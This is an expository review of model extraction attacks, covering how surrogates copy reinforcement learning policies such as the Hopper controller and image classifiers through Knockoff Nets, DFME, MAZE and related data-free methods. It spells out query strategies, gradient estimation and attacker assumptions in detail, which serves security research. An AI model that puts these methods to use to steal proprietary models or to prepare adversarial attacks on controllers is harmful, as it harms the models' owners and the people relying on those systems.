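# Model extraction attacks on deep reinforcement learning policies: methods, evidence and attacker assumptions

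## Policies, model extraction and the attacker's assumptions

A model extraction attack copies a trained machine-learning model by training a second model on its recorded outputs. The attacker gets these outputs by sending the model inputs or by watching it at work. Researchers developed the technique mainly on image classifiers. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) gathered 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of which attack image classifiers. They found the rest too scattered to support general conclusions about evaluation.

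Policies are the networks that reinforcement learning trains to choose actions. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, still described extraction attacks on policies as limited.

The model under attack is the victim and the attacker's copy is the surrogate. A query is one input to the victim together with the answer it returns. Terminology varies, and in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) list a dozen names for the surrogate alone, including "knockoff", "copycat" and "clone".

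### A policy in its environment

The simulated robot Hopper is a standard test problem in reinforcement learning. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation describes a two-dimensional, one-legged figure with a torso, thigh, leg and foot joined by three hinges. Its task is to hop forward.

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. The environment is whatever the policy acts on, in this case the simulated body and ground. OpenAI's introduction to the field, *Part 1*, defines a state as a complete description of the environment at one moment, and an observation as a description that may omit something. A Hopper policy receives 11 numbers: the height and angle of the torso, the angles of the three joints, and six velocities. These numbers are an observation because they omit the horizontal position, but the literature usually uses "state" for both. An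 action is three numbers between −1 and 1, the torques at the joints.

A policy is the rule that maps a state to an action, $a = \pi(s)$. Some policies compute a probability for each possible action and then draw one at random. *Stealthy Imitation* (Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz, 2024) trained a Hopper victim for its extraction experiments. This policy produces a normal distribution over torques but returns the mean when queried, so the same state always gets the same action.

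After each action the simulation advances by 0.008 seconds to a new state, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, and pays out a reward:

$$r_t = 1 + v_t - 0.001\,\lVert a_t \rVert^2$$

Here $v_t$ is the forward speed in metres per second, and the 1 is a reward for staying upright. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, but ends early under conditions such as the torso sinking to 0.7 metres or tilting by 0.2 radians. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode, and its return is the sum of its rewards. A Hopper that stays up for all 1,000 steps at 2.6 metres per second has a return of about 3,600. The victim policy used by Zhuang and colleagues averaged 3,593.

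One more term matters a great deal for extraction. The state distribution of a policy is how often it meets each state when it runs in its own environment. Two pages on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face happen to give a rough picture of it for Hopper. Hugging Face's *Decision Transformer model trained on expert trajectories sampled from the Gym Hopper* lists the mean and standard deviation of all 11 inputs in recordings of a strong policy, and Hugging Face's *Decision Transformer model trained on medium trajectories sampled from the Gym Hopper* does the same for a weaker one. Four of the inputs are enough to show the pattern:

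| Input | Unit | Strong policy: mean (standard deviation) | Weaker policy: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso height | m | 1.35 (0.160) | 1.31 (0.178) |
| Torso angle | rad | −0.11 (0.045) | −0.08 (0.054) |
| Forward speed | m/s | 2.61 (0.590) | 2.11 (0.852) |
| Angular velocity of the foot hinge | rad/s | 0.04 (5.844) | −0.28 (5.607) |

The robot and the physics are the same in both columns, but the weaker policy moves more slowly and less evenly, so the state distribution depends on the policy as well as the environment. An attacker who has the simulator still has to run the victim policy, or a similar one, in it to find out which states the victim visits.

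### What counts as a copy

The recorded queries and answers form the transfer dataset, $\{(s_i, \pi_v(s_i))\}$, where $\pi_v$ is the victim. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning on this dataset to train the surrogate $\pi_a$ to act much as the victim did in each recorded state. When the actions are torques, Zhuang and colleagues measure closeness with the Huber loss, which is half the squared error for errors below 1 and grows linearly beyond that, so that a few extreme answers do not dominate the loss.

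What their attacker wants is a surrogate that earns the same return as the victim. Without the environment nobody can compute that return, so the attacker minimises something else:

$$\min_{\pi_a}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S_a}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi_v(s), \pi_a(s))\big]$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $S_a$ is the distribution from which the attacker draws queries. The formula does not include $S_v$, the victim's state distribution, although the surrogate will have to perform on roughly that distribution. A surrogate can match the victim almost perfectly on $S_a$ and still fail immediately in the simulator. Even with well-chosen queries, small errors can compound and carry the surrogate into states that the transfer dataset does not cover.

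*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on privacy-preserving machine learning, distinguishes extraction in this sense from direct theft, in which someone takes the stored model file. Extraction also differs from copying the parameters, the numerical weights inside the network. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) explain why an attacker cannot determine the exact weights from answers alone if the network is built from rectified linear units, the most common kind. Multiplying everything that enters one unit by a positive number $c$ and dividing everything that leaves it by $c$ does not change the function the network computes, and neither does reordering the units. At best the attacker can find a network that agrees with the victim on every input, which Jagielski and colleagues call functionally equivalent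 extraction.

They did this for networks with one hidden layer by finding the inputs at which individual units switch on or off, then solving for the weights. The method needs 64-bit outputs and fewer hidden units than inputs. The Hopper victim is far outside those conditions, with 11 inputs and 256 units per hidden layer. Work on recovering weights has continued, for instance in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), but Zhuang and colleagues, like most who attack classifiers, only try to copy the victim's behaviour approximately.

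Approximate behaviour can mean two things, and Jagielski and colleagues gave the distinction its usual names. Accuracy extraction seeks a surrogate that does the task as well as the victim. Fidelity extraction seeks one that gives the victim's individual answers, mistakes included. For a classifier $f$, a surrogate $\hat f$ and $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i) = y_i\big), \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\big)$$

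The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 when the equation in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

A fidelity figure is hard to interpret unless the test inputs are known. Jagielski and colleagues trained surrogates repeatedly on the same labelled pictures of clothing, with the same starting weights and the same order of training batches. The surrogates agreed with each other on 93.7% of test pictures, but on only 65.7% of uniformly random inputs.

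Neither formula applies directly to Hopper, because no state has a correct label and two sets of torques are almost never identical. Return takes the place of accuracy, and the return ratio is the surrogate's average return divided by the victim's in the same environment. Fidelity requires a measure of distance between actions, such as the average loss above or $R^2$, which compares the surrogate's errors with the variation in the victim's outputs. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* uses $R^2$ for continuous outputs.

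The return ratio can also mislead. Hopper gives a reward for every step before a fall, so in the experiments of Zhuang and colleagues a surrogate that has made no queries scores 6%. In their robot-arm tasks, returns run from −50 to 0, so they had to subtract the minimum before dividing. A ratio near 100% does not establish fidelity, since two policies may hop equally fast with different torques.

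### Why anyone would copy a policy

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber give two motives for extracting a model. An attacker may want to use the model without its fees or daily limits, or may want a copy whose internals they can inspect to prepare a further attack. Jagielski and colleagues call the first motive theft and the second reconnaissance.

The main reason to steal a policy is that developing one is expensive. Zhuang and colleagues point to the need for expertise, precise simulation and tests on real equipment, and mention the control of cooling systems and engine throttle valves as uses. Their Hopper victim is a poor example because it took only about 12 hours to train on a single graphics card, while the attack took up to two hours on the same kind of card. An attacker saves much more when training the victim required a private simulator or months on physical machines.

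For reconnaissance, the attacker searches the surrogate for small changes to the sensor readings that produce bad actions, then tries them on the victim. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) prepares such changes on a surrogate learned from recordings of safe behaviour, without querying the victim during preparation. Reconnaissance depends on the surrogate's fidelity to the victim, especially near the disturbed states that the attack will produce, whereas a thief cares about the surrogate's return.

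### Questions about the attacker

Two attacks with the same return ratio can differ greatly in difficulty, depending on what the experimenters gave the attacker. Papers' own descriptions of the attacker are an unreliable guide to this. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the 47 classifier papers defined the attacker's position explicitly, and that some of those then ran experiments that did not match the definition. Their own scheme covers the attacker's data, the type of output, the architecture and the number of queries, but a scheme for attacks on policies needs to cover more.

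- Can the attacker choose inputs, or only watch? Someone who watches a robot gets states from the right distribution and nothing outside it. Choosing inputs gives more freedom, but requires an interface that accepts made-up sensor readings.
- Is there environment access, the ability to run a policy in the victim's task or a simulator of it and see the states that follow? With it, the attacker can watch the surrogate fail and collect queries where it failed. The researchers nearly always have this access themselves, since they need it to compute the return ratio, even when their imagined attacker lacks it.
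- Does the attacker know the input range, the interval of values that each component of a valid input can take? And the state distribution?
- Does the victim return probabilities or only an action? Jagielski and colleagues order classifier outputs from a bare label, through confidence scores, up to the raw values behind the scores. A policy that picks one of a few moves resembles a classifier in this respect. Hopper's three torques carry no probabilities, though three real numbers still tell more than one label.
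- Is the reward visible? An attacker with both the environment and the reward can train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning. Extraction then has to be cheaper or better than doing without the victim.
- Does the attacker know the architecture and the training algorithm? Zhuang and colleagues assume not, yet in their main experiments the surrogate has nearly the victim's architecture. When they varied it, the estimate of the state distribution hardly suffered, but the returns became more erratic.
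- How many queries may the attacker send? *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* allows 500, Zhuang and colleagues up to 50 million. At Hopper's pace of one action every 0.008 seconds, a million answers take a little over two hours, and 50 million take more than four and a half days.

Attackers who extract policies cannot be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong, as Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber observe about attackers in general. An attacker who can only watch the robot but has a simulator has some advantages and some disadvantages compared with one who can send 50 million queries blind.

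### Pixels and sensor readings

Finding the input range is hardly a problem for an attacker when the victim takes images. Each colour value of a pixel in an ordinary digital picture is a whole number from 0 to 255. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 such numbers, all in the same range. An attacker who knows only that the victim accepts pictures can therefore produce a valid input at the first attempt. The input may look like static, and the attacker still has to find out which pictures the victim normally sees, but no query falls outside the range. For this reason, the study by Zhuang and colleagues excludes policies that act on camera or screen images.

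Hopper's 11 inputs have no common scale. The documentation gives the formal range of each as minus infinity to infinity, which does not indicate their scales. In the strong policy's recordings, the standard deviation of the foot's angular velocity is about 130 times that of the torso's angle.

Stealthy Imitation starts on this task by drawing every input from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 16% of the draws put the torso angle within the permitted 0.2 radians, and 24% put the torso above 0.7 metres, so only roughly 4% of the queries describe a robot that has not already fallen. A distribution ten times as wide would cover the foot's movements, but it would reduce that share to below 1%. The victim policy still outputs torques for the fallen states, which rarely occurred in its training, and the surrogate learns these outputs along with the rest.

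Hopper's inputs come in metres, radians and seconds, but an industrial controller may combine joint angles with speeds and pressures, and an outsider may not know which number is which or what units each is in. An angle can be in degrees or radians, and atmospheric pressure is about 101,000 in pascals but about 1 in bar. The operator may also have rescaled everything before it reaches the network. The two Hugging Face pages list their means and standard deviations because their models do not work without them. Jagielski and colleagues noted that an attacker may not know a model's exact inputs, but their preliminary work suggested that this was not a serious limitation, and they left it to later research. That may be right for classifiers, but it is much harder to believe for a vector of unlabelled sensor readings.

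Hopper is public, and anyone can install it and measure the ranges in an afternoon. Such experiments assume that the attacker doesn't know them, so that Hopper can stand in for a private machine. Zhuang and colleagues have two situations in mind: a policy that the attacker can reach over a network but whose environment they have never seen, and equipment that the attacker could operate, but only slowly, expensively or at the risk of discovery. In both, the attacker still needs an interface that takes invented sensor readings and returns the policy's actions.

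## Experiments that query classifiers with borrowed images

An attacker who wants to copy an image classifier first needs images to send it. The simplest source is a public dataset built for another purpose. Before researchers tried this, the attacks in two 2016 papers obtained their inputs in other ways.

### Small models and seed inputs

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on paid prediction services such as Amazon's and BigML's. The simplest target, a logistic regression, returns the probability $f(x) = 1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)})$ for an input $x$ with $d$ components. Inverting the logistic function turns each answer into a linear equation in the $d+1$ unknowns $w$ and $\beta$, so $d+1$ suitable queries determine the whole model. Extracting a logistic regression took 41 queries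 on average. Neural networks with 20 hidden units took 5,410 on average for more than 99.9% agreement. Decision trees do not yield such equations, so the attack uses the label and confidence in each answer to identify a branch, then varies one input component at a time between its lowest and highest value until the label or confidence changes. This search requires the input range, which BigML published in a gallery along with the number and type of inputs. If a service returned only labels, the attacker could still train a new model on the recorded answers. For linear models, this gave more than 99% agreement after 827 queries on average.

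Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, wanted a surrogate for reconnaissance, on which to prepare altered images that the victim would misclassify. Their attacker gets labels only and starts from 100 to 150 handwritten digits. In each round the attacker queries the victim $O$ for labels, trains a surrogate $F$ on them, and adds an altered copy of every image $x$:

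$$x' = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(J_F(x)[O(x)]\big)$$

$J_F(x)[O(x)]$ holds the derivatives of the surrogate's output for the victim's label with respect to each pixel, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, a tenth of the pixel range. The set doubles every round, so 100 digits become 6,400 after six rounds. The victim, hosted by the company MetaMind, had an accuracy of 95%. A surrogate whose training set started with digits from the standard test set reached 81%, and one that started with digits drawn on a laptop trackpad reached 67%. The victim misclassified 84% of the altered images made using the first surrogate and 79% of those made using the second. The method is less useful for stealing a model. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences, notes that such surrogates are much less accurate than other copies, and *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes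 the method's success as limited to small datasets.

In the same work, Papernot and colleagues also queried the victim with Gaussian noise, and the surrogates did not learn, a failure that is more instructive for policies. They thought this was probably because noise does not represent the victim's inputs. Their attacker knew that every pixel lies between 0 and 1, so knowing the input range was not enough to train a surrogate.

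### Knockoff Nets

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) attacked larger victims and assumed that the attacker knew less. They found that the approach of Tramèr and colleagues performed at chance level on these victims. The attacker in *Knockoff Nets* sends images and reads the probabilities, but does not know the victim's architecture, its training data or what the output classes mean. All four victims were ResNet-34 networks. One classified 256 kinds of object, another 200 species of bird, the third 67 kinds of indoor scene and the fourth five grades of diabetic eye disease.

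The attacker first chooses a collection of images to send to the victim. Orekondy and colleagues used ImageNet, with 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, and a subset of OpenImages, with 550,000 pictures from the photo site Flickr. For comparison, they also used the victim's own training images, and a pool of 2.2 million pictures that included the training images of all four victims.

Random sampling draws from the collection without regard to the answers. It can waste queries, for instance on dogs when the victim classifies birds. Adaptive sampling uses the answers to learn which categories deserve more queries. It relies on the category labels that come with the collection, arranged in a tree from coarse to fine, and keeps a score $H(z)$ for each branch $z$. The probability of taking a branch, and the change in its score after the victim has answered, are:

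$$p_t(z) = \frac{e^{H_t(z)}}{\sum_{z'} e^{H_t(z')}}, \qquad H_{t+1}(z_t) = H_t(z_t) + \alpha\,(r_t - \bar r_t)\,\big(1 - p_t(z_t)\big)$$

Here $z_t$ is the branch taken, $r_t$ the reward for the resulting pictures, $\bar r_t$ the recent average reward and $\alpha$ a step size. Categories with above-average rewards become more likely to be chosen. The attacker uses reinforcement learning to choose queries, but the victim is still a classifier.

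Orekondy and colleagues tried several rewards. The certainty reward is the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities, on the assumption that victims are most confident about pictures like those in their training data. The diversity reward favours classes that have been rare in recent answers, and the loss reward favours pictures for which the surrogate's output still differs from the victim's. Rewarding uncertainty, a common way to choose examples for humans to label, did worse because the pictures the victim was unsure about were mostly irrelevant to its task. Tramèr and colleagues had found, by contrast, that queries near the boundary between two classes helped most, but their models were small and took short vectors with known ranges as inputs, not photographs of unrelated things.

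The surrogate starts from a network already trained on ImageNet and learns to reproduce the recorded probabilities by minimising the cross-entropy $-\sum_k y_k \log \hat y_k$, where $y_k$ is the victim's probability for class $k$ and $\hat y_k$ is the surrogate's. The recorded probabilities often don't describe what the images show. For example, one ImageNet picture is labelled 81% Homer Simpson and 7% refrigerator in the transfer dataset. The surrogate still learned to recognise Homer Simpson in test pictures, even though its training data contained no pictures of him.

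The table gives percentage accuracy on the victim's test images, with the ratio to the victim's own accuracy in brackets. The surrogates that used public collections had 60,000 queries each.

| Victim's task | Victim itself | Surrogate from victim's training images | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, adaptive | OpenImages, random | OpenImages, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 78.8 | 82.6 (1.05) | 75.4 (0.96) | 76.2 (0.97) | 73.6 (0.93) | 74.2 (0.94) |
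| Birds | 76.5 | 70.3 (0.92) | 68.0 (0.89) | 69.7 (0.91) | 65.6 (0.86) | 70.1 (0.92) |
| Indoor scenes | 74.9 | 74.4 (0.99) | 66.5 (0.89) | 69.9 (0.93) | 69.9 (0.93) | 70.2 (0.94) |
| Eye disease | 58.1 | 54.3 (0.93) | 47.7 (0.82) | 44.6 (0.77) | 47.0 (0.81) | 47.7 (0.82) |

Adaptive sampling with ImageNet lowered accuracy on eye disease by three points, although Orekondy and colleagues describe the gain from adaptive sampling as consistent. The eye disease victim gave confident answers to every picture, so the certainty reward carried little information. Adaptive sampling helped most with the pooled collection, where it reached 68.3% on birds after 10,000 queries, while random sampling needed 60,000 to reach the same accuracy. According to the appendix to the 2018 preprint of *Knockoff Nets*, this was because the sampler first picked out the victim's own training images, then moved on to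 images of ostriches and jaguars when these ran out.

The ratios for eye disease overstate the attack's success. The test set has five equally common grades, so guessing scores 20%, which is already a ratio of 0.34. Random sampling from ImageNet recovered 82% of the victim's total accuracy, but only 73% of its accuracy above guessing.

Restricting the classifier's output did not stop the attack. On the object classifier, surrogates trained on the top label alone kept 76% to 84% of the accuracy that full probabilities gave. Those trained on the two highest probabilities kept 91%, and those trained on the five highest kept 96%. Rounding the probabilities to two decimals lowered accuracy by only 1%. The surrogate's architecture mattered little so long as it was large enough. A ResNet-34 surrogate copied a VGG-16 victim about as well as a VGG-16 surrogate copied a ResNet-34 victim, although the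 two networks belong to different families. AlexNet, an older and simpler network, did worst, and the most complex networks did best.

Orekondy and colleagues also attacked a commercial service that recognises facial characteristics, spending about $30 on queries. The surrogates reached 76% to 82% of the service's performance on test sets whose labels came from the service and were manually screened. The attacker knew what the outputs meant and queried the service only with pictures of faces, because it returns nothing for a picture without one.

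### How much the collection has to overlap

Orekondy and colleagues conclude that any large and diverse set of images can serve as queries. ImageNet and OpenImages gave ratios within 0.04 of each other under random sampling. Comparing class lists by hand, they found that ImageNet covers 42% of the object classes, 15% of the indoor scenes, 1% of the bird species and none of the eye-disease grades, with similar or lower figures for OpenImages. The bird surrogate still reached 89% of the victim's accuracy with ImageNet queries. The preprint's appendix reports accuracy above 70% both on classes that the collection covered and on those it did not. Removing part of the overlap from the pooled collection hardly affected random sampling.

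Shared classes are a narrow measure of overlap, however. ImageNet has a category for hummingbirds and the bird victim has three species of hummingbird, but none of these count as shared. ImageNet also had plenty of bird images to query with, and when the adaptive sampler used it to attack the bird victim, the categories it chose most often included goldfinch, house finch, junco and indigo bunting. Even so, about 6,000 of the victim's own training images produced a better bird surrogate than 60,000 images from ImageNet.

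Eye disease is the fairest test because neither public collection has a class for it, and it had the lowest ratios. The result is inconclusive, though, because the victim classifier was weak and even its own training images gave a ratio of only 0.93.

All four victims and their surrogates also started from weights trained on ImageNet, so an attacker who queried with ImageNet images was using data that had already shaped the victim. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), a re-test of the attack, again let the attacker start from a pretrained network, draw queries from ImageNet and receive complete probabilities. According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the re-test found that a surrogate with a different architecture performed well provided that both it and the victim were pretrained. Some of the attack's success may therefore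 come from the pretraining that the two networks shared.

Some later experiments relax the original restriction on data. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses Knockoff Nets with adaptive sampling but sets aside 20% of each victim's own dataset for the attack, so the attacker has the right input distribution from the start.

### What these attackers had

All three attackers choose their inputs. Environment access and a visible reward have no counterpart here, because a classifier handles each picture separately and its answer does not affect which picture comes next. The remaining access questions have these answers:

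| | Tramèr and colleagues | Papernot and colleagues | Orekondy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of inputs | Computed by the attacker | Altered copies of a few seeds | Public photographs |
| Input range | Known, in BigML's case from the service | Known pixel range | Known pixel range |
| Input distribution | Not needed | Small sample | Unknown, approximated by the collection |
| Answers | Probabilities, or labels only | Labels only | Probabilities, or shortened versions |
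| Architecture | Type of model known or guessed | Unknown | Unknown, but pretrained like the victim |
| Queries | 41 on average for logistic regression | 6,400 from 100 seeds | 60,000 |

### Pictures from pretrained generators

An attacker without a suitable image collection can generate one with a diffusion model, which produces images from a written description, or prompt. Anyone can download a trained model. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Stealix* that earlier attacks with such models relied heavily on handwritten prompts, so the attacker had to know the names of the victim's classes and how to describe them. Stealix removes both requirements by automatically evolving the prompts so that the generated images come closer to the victim's training data.

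The project page for *Stealix* shows examples from EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures in ten classes such as forest, highway and pasture. It pairs a seed picture from each class with the prompt that the method arrived at. The attacker then trains the surrogate on pictures generated from these prompts. The attacker therefore no longer needs a collection that covers the victim's subject, but still needs a few relevant pictures, as Papernot's attacker did. The method also works only if the generator was trained on something close enough to the victim's subject, so the attacker still relies indirectly on a public collection. Generators that the attacker trains from scratch against the victim need millions of queries, according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*.

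Zhuang's (2025) dissertation, *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models*, includes Stealix and an attack on medical models that take both images and text. The latter modifies ordinary photographs to suit the model's domain, so the attacker needs no medical images. The dissertation also includes Stealthy Imitation, the attack on Hopper and other control tasks, which uses neither a collection of images nor a pretrained generator.

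### From pictures to states

Training a surrogate on the target model's recorded answers carried over to policies almost unchanged, where it is called behavioural cloning. An attacker may not need to know the units of the inputs. Tramèr and colleagues observed that when a model's first layer is linear, any rescaling of the inputs can be treated as part of that layer's weights. A surrogate can learn those weights along with the rest if the queries fall in the right region of the input space.

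This source of queries did not transfer to attacks on reinforcement learning policies. A photograph of a dog is a valid input to a bird classifier, and even to one that grades eye disease. But eleven numbers recorded from Hopper are useless for querying a throttle valve controller, whose inputs have different meanings and may differ in number. Recordings of Hopper exist because it is a public test problem. For a private controller, there is no public collection of states and no generator pretrained on such states.

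The certainty reward also has no direct equivalent for a policy that returns only torques, since torques don't indicate whether the state was familiar. Papernot's seeds look more promising, as an attacker might obtain a few recorded states and generate a larger set from them. But the method moves every pixel by the same amount, which makes sense only because all pixels share a range. In Hopper, a step of 0.1 is half the permitted torso tilt but a negligible change in the foot's angular velocity.

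## Experiments that query classifiers with generated inputs

In data-free extraction, the attacker trains a second network, the generator, to turn random numbers into inputs for the victim, and uses the victim's outputs to improve the generator. Because the attacker needs no image collection or sample inputs, the method in principle suits a private controller, for which no public collection of states exists.

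The method grew out of knowledge distillation, in which the owner of a large teacher network trains a smaller student network on the teacher's outputs. Distillation usually reuses the teacher's training data. Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, looked for a way to distill without this data, which owners often keep private or no longer have. One of their examples is a reinforcement learning policy whose training environment may no longer exist.

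### Distillation with the teacher's gradients

Micaelli and Storkey's generator turns 100 random numbers into an image $x$. Teacher and student each assign probabilities $T_i(x)$ and $S_i(x)$ to the classes, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_i T_i(x)\,\log\frac{T_i(x)}{S_i(x)}$$

Training alternates between one step that updates the generator to increase the divergence and ten steps that update the student to reduce it. The generator therefore keeps shifting toward images that the student has not yet learned.

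Improving the generator requires the gradient, which describes how the divergence changes with each pixel. The gradient depends on both the teacher and the student. With the teacher's weights, its owner can compute the gradient exactly by backpropagation.

The main test was CIFAR-10, which contains small colour pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The teacher's accuracy was 94.7% and the student's was 83.7%. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house-number digits, the student reached 94.1%, against 95.9% for a student distilled with all the real training images. The student was also trained to match the teacher's internal activations, which an outsider cannot see. Without activation matching, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about two percentage points on average.

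Fang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation*, explained why the generator should look for inputs on which the student and teacher disagree. The student's true error is its average difference from the teacher over all possible images, which nobody can sample evenly. The average difference on the inputs where the two differ most is at least as large, so training the student on those inputs lowers an upper bound on its true error. The bound holds only if the generator finds them.

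Fang and colleagues also replaced the KL divergence with the mean absolute difference between outputs, because the gradient of the KL divergence shrinks as the student approaches the teacher, and the generator stops learning. With the new loss, a student reached 93.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the teacher's 95.5%. Fang and colleagues considered the teacher's gradient indispensable early in training, because an untrained student provides no information about which inputs are hard. An attacker who can only send queries does not have that gradient.

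### Data-Free Model Extraction

Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, showed that a very rough estimate of the gradient is enough. Their attack, DFME, assumes a victim $V$ that accepts any image and returns the probability of each class. The attacker trains a surrogate $S$ and a generator $G$ as follows:

1. Draw random vectors $z$ from a normal distribution and turn them into 256 images $x = G(z)$.
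2. Query the victim with each image and with a slightly altered copy. Estimate the gradient of the loss from the two answers, and change the generator so that the loss grows.
3. Generate five fresh batches one after another, query the victim with each, and change the surrogate so that the loss shrinks.
4. Repeat until the query budget runs out.

Generator and surrogate thus play a game over the same loss:

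$$\min_S \max_G\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathcal{L}(G(z))\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} |v_i(x) - s_i(x)|$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, and $v_i$ and $s_i$ are the logits of the victim and surrogate, the raw values from which a classifier computes its probabilities. The attacker sees only the victim's probabilities, but their logarithms differ from the logits by a constant that is the same for every class. Truong and colleagues remove this constant by subtracting the average logarithm, so probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. In the three networks they checked, the logits averaged close to zero, so this recovers them almost exactly. On CIFAR-10 the surrogate reached 88.1% accuracy with the correction, 73.2% with uncorrected logarithms and 76.7% with the KL divergence as the loss. An attacker would not need the correction for a policy that returns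 torques, since torques do not have to sum to one.

The gradient estimate uses forward differences. For an input with $d$ components, the attacker picks $m$ random directions $u_i$ of length 1, takes a small step $\epsilon$ along each and records how much the loss changes:

$$\hat\nabla \mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{\mathcal{L}(x+\epsilon u_i)-\mathcal{L}(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i$$

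Suppose an input has two components, and near $x = (0.3, 0.2)$ the loss equals $2x_1 + x_2$. The true gradient is $(2, 1)$, but the attacker knows only that the loss at $x$ is 0.800. A step of 0.001 in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ raises it to 0.802. The estimate is $2 \times 0.002/0.001 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2)$, which is too large and tilted towards the second component, but still points in a direction that increases the loss. A second step from $x$, in the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$, raises the loss to 0.801 and gives $(1.6, -1.2)$. The average of the two estimates is exactly the true gradient, $(2, 1)$, because the two directions are at right angles and the input has only two components.

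DFME estimates the gradient from a single random direction, although a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 components. The estimate is therefore almost perpendicular to the true gradient, with an average cosine of only about 0.014. However, it never points in a direction that lowers the loss, because DFME reverses its sign when the loss falls. When Truong and colleagues reversed half of the estimates at random, the surrogate's accuracy never passed 20%. Using ten directions instead of one improves the estimate but reduces the share of queries that train the surrogate from 71% to 31%. Reaching 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 took 10 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten.

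The attacker estimates the gradient with respect to the generated image, then backpropagates it through the generator, whose weights the attacker has. Estimating the gradient directly for the generator's millions of weights would take far more queries.

On SVHN, the surrogate reached 95.2% accuracy after 2 million queries, 0.99 times the victim's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it reached 0.92 times the victim's accuracy after 20 million queries and 0.94 times after 30 million. These query counts exclude the queries used to find good settings for the attack, and accuracy can be sensitive to those settings. A real attacker would also have no test images for telling good settings from bad ones.

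The SVHN result is weaker evidence for the generator than it seems, because the surrogate still reached 84.1% when Truong and colleagues queried the victim with pure random noise. On CIFAR-10, noise gave 10.0%, no better than guessing, so the generator accounts for that whole result. But even on CIFAR-10, querying with at most 50,000 different pictures from the related set CIFAR-100 worked better than the generator, and the surrogate reached 93.5%. Pictures of house numbers gave 66.6% and handwritten digits 37.2%. The millions of queries a generator needs are therefore justified when the attacker has no pictures resembling the victim's training data.

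### Probabilities, labels and explanations

*MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) describes a very similar attack, developed at the same time. The victim again returns probabilities. MAZE uses the KL divergence, ten directions for each gradient estimate and a budget of 30 million queries, and it retrains the surrogate on old queries to prevent forgetting. Across four image tasks, the paper reports surrogates with 0.91 to 0.99 times the victim's accuracy, including 0.97 on CIFAR-10. Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce the CIFAR-10 result with 20 million queries and reached at most 0.48. They worked from the paper alone because Kariyappa and colleagues had declined to share their code, so the 0.97 deserves some caution.

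As a control, Kariyappa and colleagues repeated the MAZE attack with the victim's exact gradient, as if the attacker had its weights. The clone's accuracy rose by 3.8% on average with budgets between 1.25 and 20 million queries, and the gain was negligible with 30 million. On these tasks, an attacker without the gradient could make up for it with more queries. In another variant, the attacker had 100 of the victim's training images. The clone's accuracy then rose to between 0.97 and 1.0 times the victim's, with 2 to 24 times fewer queries, which suggests that even a small set of recorded states could help someone attack a policy.

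Forward differences stop working when the victim returns only its top label. A step of 0.001 almost never changes the label, so the estimated gradient is nearly always zero. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, used the surrogate's gradient instead of the victim's. Their method, DFMS, steers the generator towards either unrelated public images or artificial images of random shapes on coloured backgrounds. Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, object that using the artificial images as a prior is no longer strictly data-free.

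Beetham and colleagues train two surrogates, $S_1$ and $S_2$, on the same answers, and the generator looks for images on which the surrogates disagree with each other. The attacker has the weights of both and can compute the gradient exactly. The justification is the triangle inequality:

$$\lVert S_1(x) - S_2(x)\rVert \;\le\; \lVert S_1(x) - V(x)\rVert + \lVert S_2(x) - V(x)\rVert$$

If the surrogates disagree on an input, at least one of them must differ from the victim. But both can make the same mistake, and the generator is not rewarded for producing inputs that would expose it. Training the generator requires no queries, so the attack uses 5/7 as many queries as DFME for the same number of training steps.

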